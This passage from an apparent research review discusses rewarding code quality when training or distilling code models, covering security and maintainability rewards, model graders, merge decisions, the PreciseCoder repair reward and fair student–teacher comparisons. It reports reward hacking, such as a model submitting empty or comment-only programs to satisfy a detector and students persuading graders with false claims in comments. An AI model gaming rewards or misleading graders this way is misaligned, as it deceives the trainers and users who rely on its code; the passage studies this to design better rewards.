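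Scores fell much less on two other benchmarks. The share of programs with no detected flaw fell from 39.0% to 34.8% on a broader security benchmark, and from 15.8% to 15.0% on a maintainability benchmark.

Training the student to imitate the benchmark's own safe solutions worked less well than the combined reward, with 72.9% of programs meeting both criteria. This supports the argument that a ranking signal can make a student better than the examples it might have copied. But the same detector supplied the reward and scored the results, so the 100% shows that the student satisfied this detector, not that its code was secure. In an early experiment with a quality reward and no tests, the model learned to submit programs that were empty or contained only comments, because a detector can find nothing wrong in them.

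Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, weight the reward 0.6 for function and 0.4 for security, which they measure with Bandit, a scanner for Python. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model and tested each version on 20 prompts. Bandit found no problems in any program, so the security reward did not distinguish between versions. The best version passed at least one test on one of the 20 prompts. The pilot therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a security reward works.

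Its formula can reward an empty file more than a program that passes every test. The functional part gives 0.4 to a program that runs without an error, even if it prints nothing. An empty file also has no Bandit findings, so it scores 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64. A program that passes every test but gets zero for security scores 0.60. A trainer can avoid this by giving credit for quality only to programs that pass the tests.

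A student can also satisfy an analyser with real programs that are no better. Kadam tested a loop in which a model receives the analyser's warnings and revises its code. On four models, the loop reduced maintainability warnings per thousand lines by 61% to 64% compared with a single attempt. But for all four, a model judge rated the revised code lower than the best of four ordinary attempts. Human raters also scored it lower, by 0.14 on a five-point scale, although the uncertainty was about 0.26. Two models trained by reinforcement learning with a combined reward also had far fewer warnings, but the human raters put them only 0.07 above the best of four.

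### Written criteria and model graders

A language model can score each program against criteria the trainer writes, including standards that no analyser has a rule for, such as using a new function everywhere it belongs. The student may learn to persuade this grader, as the science student in *OPD Before RL* did by claiming that its answers met the criteria. Kadam notes that length can also distort a model's judgement. A trainer can remove the student's explanation and show the grader only the patch, but the student can still make claims in code comments.

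*CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice false claims about code. Each item is a review comment on a real pull request. The model can search the project and must decide whether the comment is technically correct. The test set has 229 correct comments and 130 incorrect ones.

| Judge | Accuracy | Incorrect comments caught |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "correct" | 63.8% | 0% |
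| GPT-5.5 | 65.5% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.1% | 11.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 70.5% | 20.8% |
| Sentinel, trained for this task | 76.6% | 37.7% |

GPT-5.5 caught 12 of the 130 incorrect comments and was less than two points more accurate than a judge that accepts every comment. The scoring was lenient, because a model got credit for correcting a comment's error even if it then gave the wrong verdict.

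These rates may not carry over to grading a student's patches. The models judged comments about code, not the code itself, and the researchers artificially created 370 of the 435 incorrect comments in the full benchmark by reversing a claim, changing a name or moving a comment elsewhere in the patch. Still, a grader that accepts most false statements about code will probably accept many of a student's false statements about its own code, as a judge in *ImpossibleBench* accepted the excuse of "backward compatibility".

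Sentinel is itself a distilled student, with 30 billion parameters. Its teacher, GPT-5.6 Sol, had access to the correct verdicts during training. Sentinel beat every model in the comparison, but Pan and colleagues did not test GPT-5.6 Sol without the verdicts, so nobody knows whether the student surpassed its teacher. The result does suggest that developers should train and test a grader for the job instead of relying on a strong general model. Choosing a grader from a different model family than the teacher should also reduce the blind spots that grader and teacher share, though it can't remove those that all current models have.

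### Human merge decisions

A maintainer's decision to accept a patch is the closest measure of "better code", but reviewing takes too long for these decisions to be used as a direct reward. NVIDIA's short contest programming stage for Nemotron-Cascade produced 64 × 128 × 8 = 65,536 programs, which would take almost 11,000 hours to review at ten minutes each. A trainer would have to collect a few thousand decisions and train a model to predict the rest, and the student could then exploit that model's mistakes.

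Merge decisions are noisy, as METR's 68% approval rate for already merged human patches shows. They also depend on what a reviewer notices. A student trained on them might learn to write short, conventional patches with reassuring descriptions, and it would rarely be penalised for subtle changes in the code's behaviour if reviewers usually missed them. Merge decisions therefore work best alongside tests, which catch some of the faults that reviewers miss in a tidy patch.

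### Rewarding precise repairs

In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) reward a model for changing only the lines that a repair needs, which is one narrow part of code quality. They first trained Qwen3.5-4B to repair faulty programs with a test reward alone. After the pass rate levelled off, the average edit on the training tasks grew from about 3.9 lines to 8.3. When given 200 correct programs to debug, the model left 30.8% of them unchanged at the start of training and 20.5% near the end.

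The reward explains both changes. A one-line repair and a full rewrite earned the same reward if they passed the tests, so the model had no incentive to keep its edits small. Every training program contained a fault, so returning a program unchanged always earned zero, which taught the model that there is always something to fix.

The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for large edits. But in samples from the untrained models, making a small edit had a correlation of only 0.13 to 0.14 with passing the tests, so a student can shrink its edits without repairing anything. Zhan and colleagues instead check whether each edit does useful work:

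1. For each fault, they take the reference repair and replace its change for that fault with the student's. If the resulting program passes the tests, the student has fixed the fault.
2. They find the smallest part of the student's change that still fixes it.
3. *Precision* is the share of the student's edited lines that were needed. (A cap prevents an unnecessarily long fix from counting as fully needed.) *Recall* is the share of faults fixed, and it counts as 1 if the whole program passes.
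4. They combine the two as F₁ and add the result to the binary test result T:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \qquad r = \tfrac{2}{3}\,T + \tfrac{1}{3}\,F_1$$

Suppose a program has one wrong line, and the student corrects it but also changes three lines that were fine. The program passes, so recall is 1. Precision is 1/4, F₁ is 0.4 and the reward is 0.8. A repair that changes only the wrong line gets a reward of 1.

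Training compares the test results and the F₁ scores separately within each group of six rollouts, then combines them. With these weights, a passing program always gets a higher advantage than a failing one in its group. When all six rollouts pass, as they did in 51% of the groups in one run, the test results cannot rank them, but F₁ still favours the more precise repairs.

Both parts of F₁ matter. For the 4B model, adding precision alone to the test result gave an edit precision of 69.0% but a pass rate of only 52.3%, since the safest way to avoid needless edits is to attempt less. Adding recall alone gave a higher pass rate, 57.2%, but a precision of only 52.2%. Combining the two gave a pass rate of 55.3% and a precision of 64.9%.

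The researchers trained on 5,274 Python programs with single-line faults and tested on 1,205 others. The last column of the next table comes from a separate set of 1,512 correct programs.

| Model | Passes the tests | Edit precision | Lines edited | Leaves correct code unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 41.2% | 43.9% | 13.7 | 36.6% |
| 9B, tests only | 63.9% | 41.7% | 11.9 | 30.7% |
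| 9B, tests and a size penalty | 59.3% | 67.0% | 3.5 | 47.0% |
| 9B, PreciseCoder | 62.5% | 67.7% | 3.0 | 51.6% |
| 27B, PreciseCoder | 79.3% | 79.2% | 2.6 | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.1% | 61.5% | 4.1 | 48.0% |

PreciseCoder kept nearly all the gain in pass rate while making the average edit a quarter as large as under the test-only reward. The size penalty gave almost the same precision, but the 9B model's pass rate was several points lower. The table also qualifies the claim that test rewards cause needless edits. On these held-out programs, the 9B and 4B models trained on tests alone each edited slightly fewer lines than their untrained versions. Both models edited far too much before training, and the test reward did little to reduce this. The growth in edit size appeared during training, on the training tasks.

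The results on correct programs depended on the prompt, which stated that the code contained bugs. With a different prompt that instructed the models to check first, the untrained 9B model left 71.0% of the correct programs unchanged, the PreciseCoder version 73.7%, and the model trained on tests alone only 51.5%. An instruction can therefore give an untrained model most of the new reward's benefit on correct code, but it doesn't fully undo the effect of test-only training.

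The gains also carried over to larger tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the 9B model resolved 32.7% of issues, compared with 28.1% after test-only training. Its successful patches changed 29% more lines than the developers' fixes, compared with 58% more for the test-only model.

The method needs a reference repair for every training task, which limits it to faults that someone has already fixed. The researchers also didn't ask reviewers about the patches. But developers in Zhu and colleagues' study mostly preferred repairs with less excess editing, so precision probably reflects something reviewers care about.

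### What a 9B model can teach larger ones

Zhan and colleagues then gave five stronger models the 9B PreciseCoder model's reasoning on each task before those models wrote their own repair of the same program. The researchers did not retrain the stronger models.

| Model receiving the reasoning | Change in edit precision | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | +12.4 points | −0.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +11.1 | +4.3 |
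| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | +5.6 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +5.5 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +4.6 | +1.2 |

The controls show that the new reward explains only part of this gain. With reasoning from the untrained 9B model, Qwen3.6-27B gained 2.6 points of precision but lost 7.4 points in pass rate. Reasoning from the model trained on tests alone added 7.4 points of precision, compared with an average of 10.1 for three PreciseCoder runs and 11.1 for the model trained with the size penalty. Reasoning from models trained in other ways therefore produced most of the same gain. The simple size penalty did as well as PreciseCoder on precision, though it raised the pass rate slightly less.

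The reasoning may help mainly by locating the fault. The PreciseCoder model's reasoning quoted every faulty line on 71% of the tasks, and a larger model that is shown the faulty lines has less need to change other code.

A small model can therefore exceed a much larger one on an aspect of code quality that its training rewards. The 9B model's edits were more precise than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the prompt asked both models for minimal edits. But GPT-5.6 Sol repaired far more of the programs, and a precise edit is useless if it doesn't fix the fault. The 9B model had also been trained on thousands of similar tasks with the same prompt, scored by the same measure.

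The comparison doesn't show a student surpassing its teacher either. PreciseCoder began with Qwen's own models and used no solutions from stronger models, so the larger models it beat on precision were not its teachers. But the method carries over to distillation. After imitation, a trainer who can measure one part of quality precisely could add that measurement to the test reward, and might well get a student that beats its teacher on that part.

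### A fair comparison of student and teacher

Nobody appears to have published a study in which reviewers blindly compare a student's code with its own teacher's. Distillation research usually evaluates code only with tests. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), for example, uses the pass rate as its main outcome and acknowledges that this does not measure maintainability or security. Research on code quality has a similar gap, since only 70 of the 628 studies in Kadam's review measured any quality beyond the one they were trying to improve.

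A trainer could run the comparison as follows:

1. **Choose the same new tasks for both models.** They should postdate both models' training data and come from projects that the student did not practise on.
2. **Give both models equal budgets.** This covers the number of attempts, the tokens, the tools and the prompt. Kadam found that much of the reported benefit of quality techniques disappears when the baseline gets as many calls. If a quality grader helped to train the student, the teacher should also get a run in which that grader picks the best of several attempts. A student that can't beat this has learned nothing that selection wouldn't provide.
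3. **Run unseen tests.** They should come from a different source than the reward tests. Someone should also read a sample of the failed patches, since tests sometimes reject correct work.
4. **Have people review the patches blind and in pairs.** Reviewers see both patches for a task in random order, without the models' explanations. They accept or reject each one, give a reason, and then say which they prefer. At least two people should review each pair.
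5. **Mix in human patches.** The share of these that reviewers accept shows how strict they are.

Removing the names may not be enough to hide which model wrote a patch. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) had a small model guess which of two answers came from the teacher. Distillation roughly halved the small model's advantage over chance, but clues remained, especially in coding and in style. Running both patches through the same automatic formatter removes some clues without hiding the structure that reviewers need to judge. Asking reviewers afterwards to guess which model wrote each patch shows whether the blinding worked.

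### An example in which the order reverses

Suppose a student and its teacher attempt the same 1,000 tasks, and assume for simplicity that reviewers would reject every patch that fails the tests. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that pass the tests | 660 (66%) | 600 (60%) |
| Share of those that reviewers accept | 50% | 62% |
| Usable patches | 330 (33%) | 372 (37%) |

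The student scores six points higher than the teacher on the tests but about four points lower on usable patches. It would match the teacher on usable patches if reviewers accepted 56% of its passing patches.

If the reviewers accept 68% of the human patches, dividing each model's acceptance rate by that figure, as METR did, gives 49% for the student and 55% for the teacher. Dividing both rates by the same number doesn't change their order, but the human baseline helps in judging how far either model is from a human contributor.

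This comparison needs many tasks. Suppose only one of the two models writes a usable patch on 30% of them. With 1,000 tasks, the 95% interval for the teacher's lead is then about 4.2 ± 3.4 points, which just excludes a tie. With 500 tasks it is 4.2 ± 4.8, and the trainer could not tell which model was better.

The totals also don't show why the student fell behind. It may write slightly worse code on every task. Or it may write code as good as its teacher's on the tasks they both pass, while reviewers reject nearly all its other passing patches. For example, suppose both models pass the same 500 tasks, and reviewers accept 310 of each model's patches on those tasks. Given the totals, reviewers would have accepted only 20 of the student's other 160 passing patches, compared with 62 of the teacher's other 100. If reviewers rejected the student's patches because the code doesn't work, the trainer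 needs better tests, and rewarding readable code would do little to close the gap.
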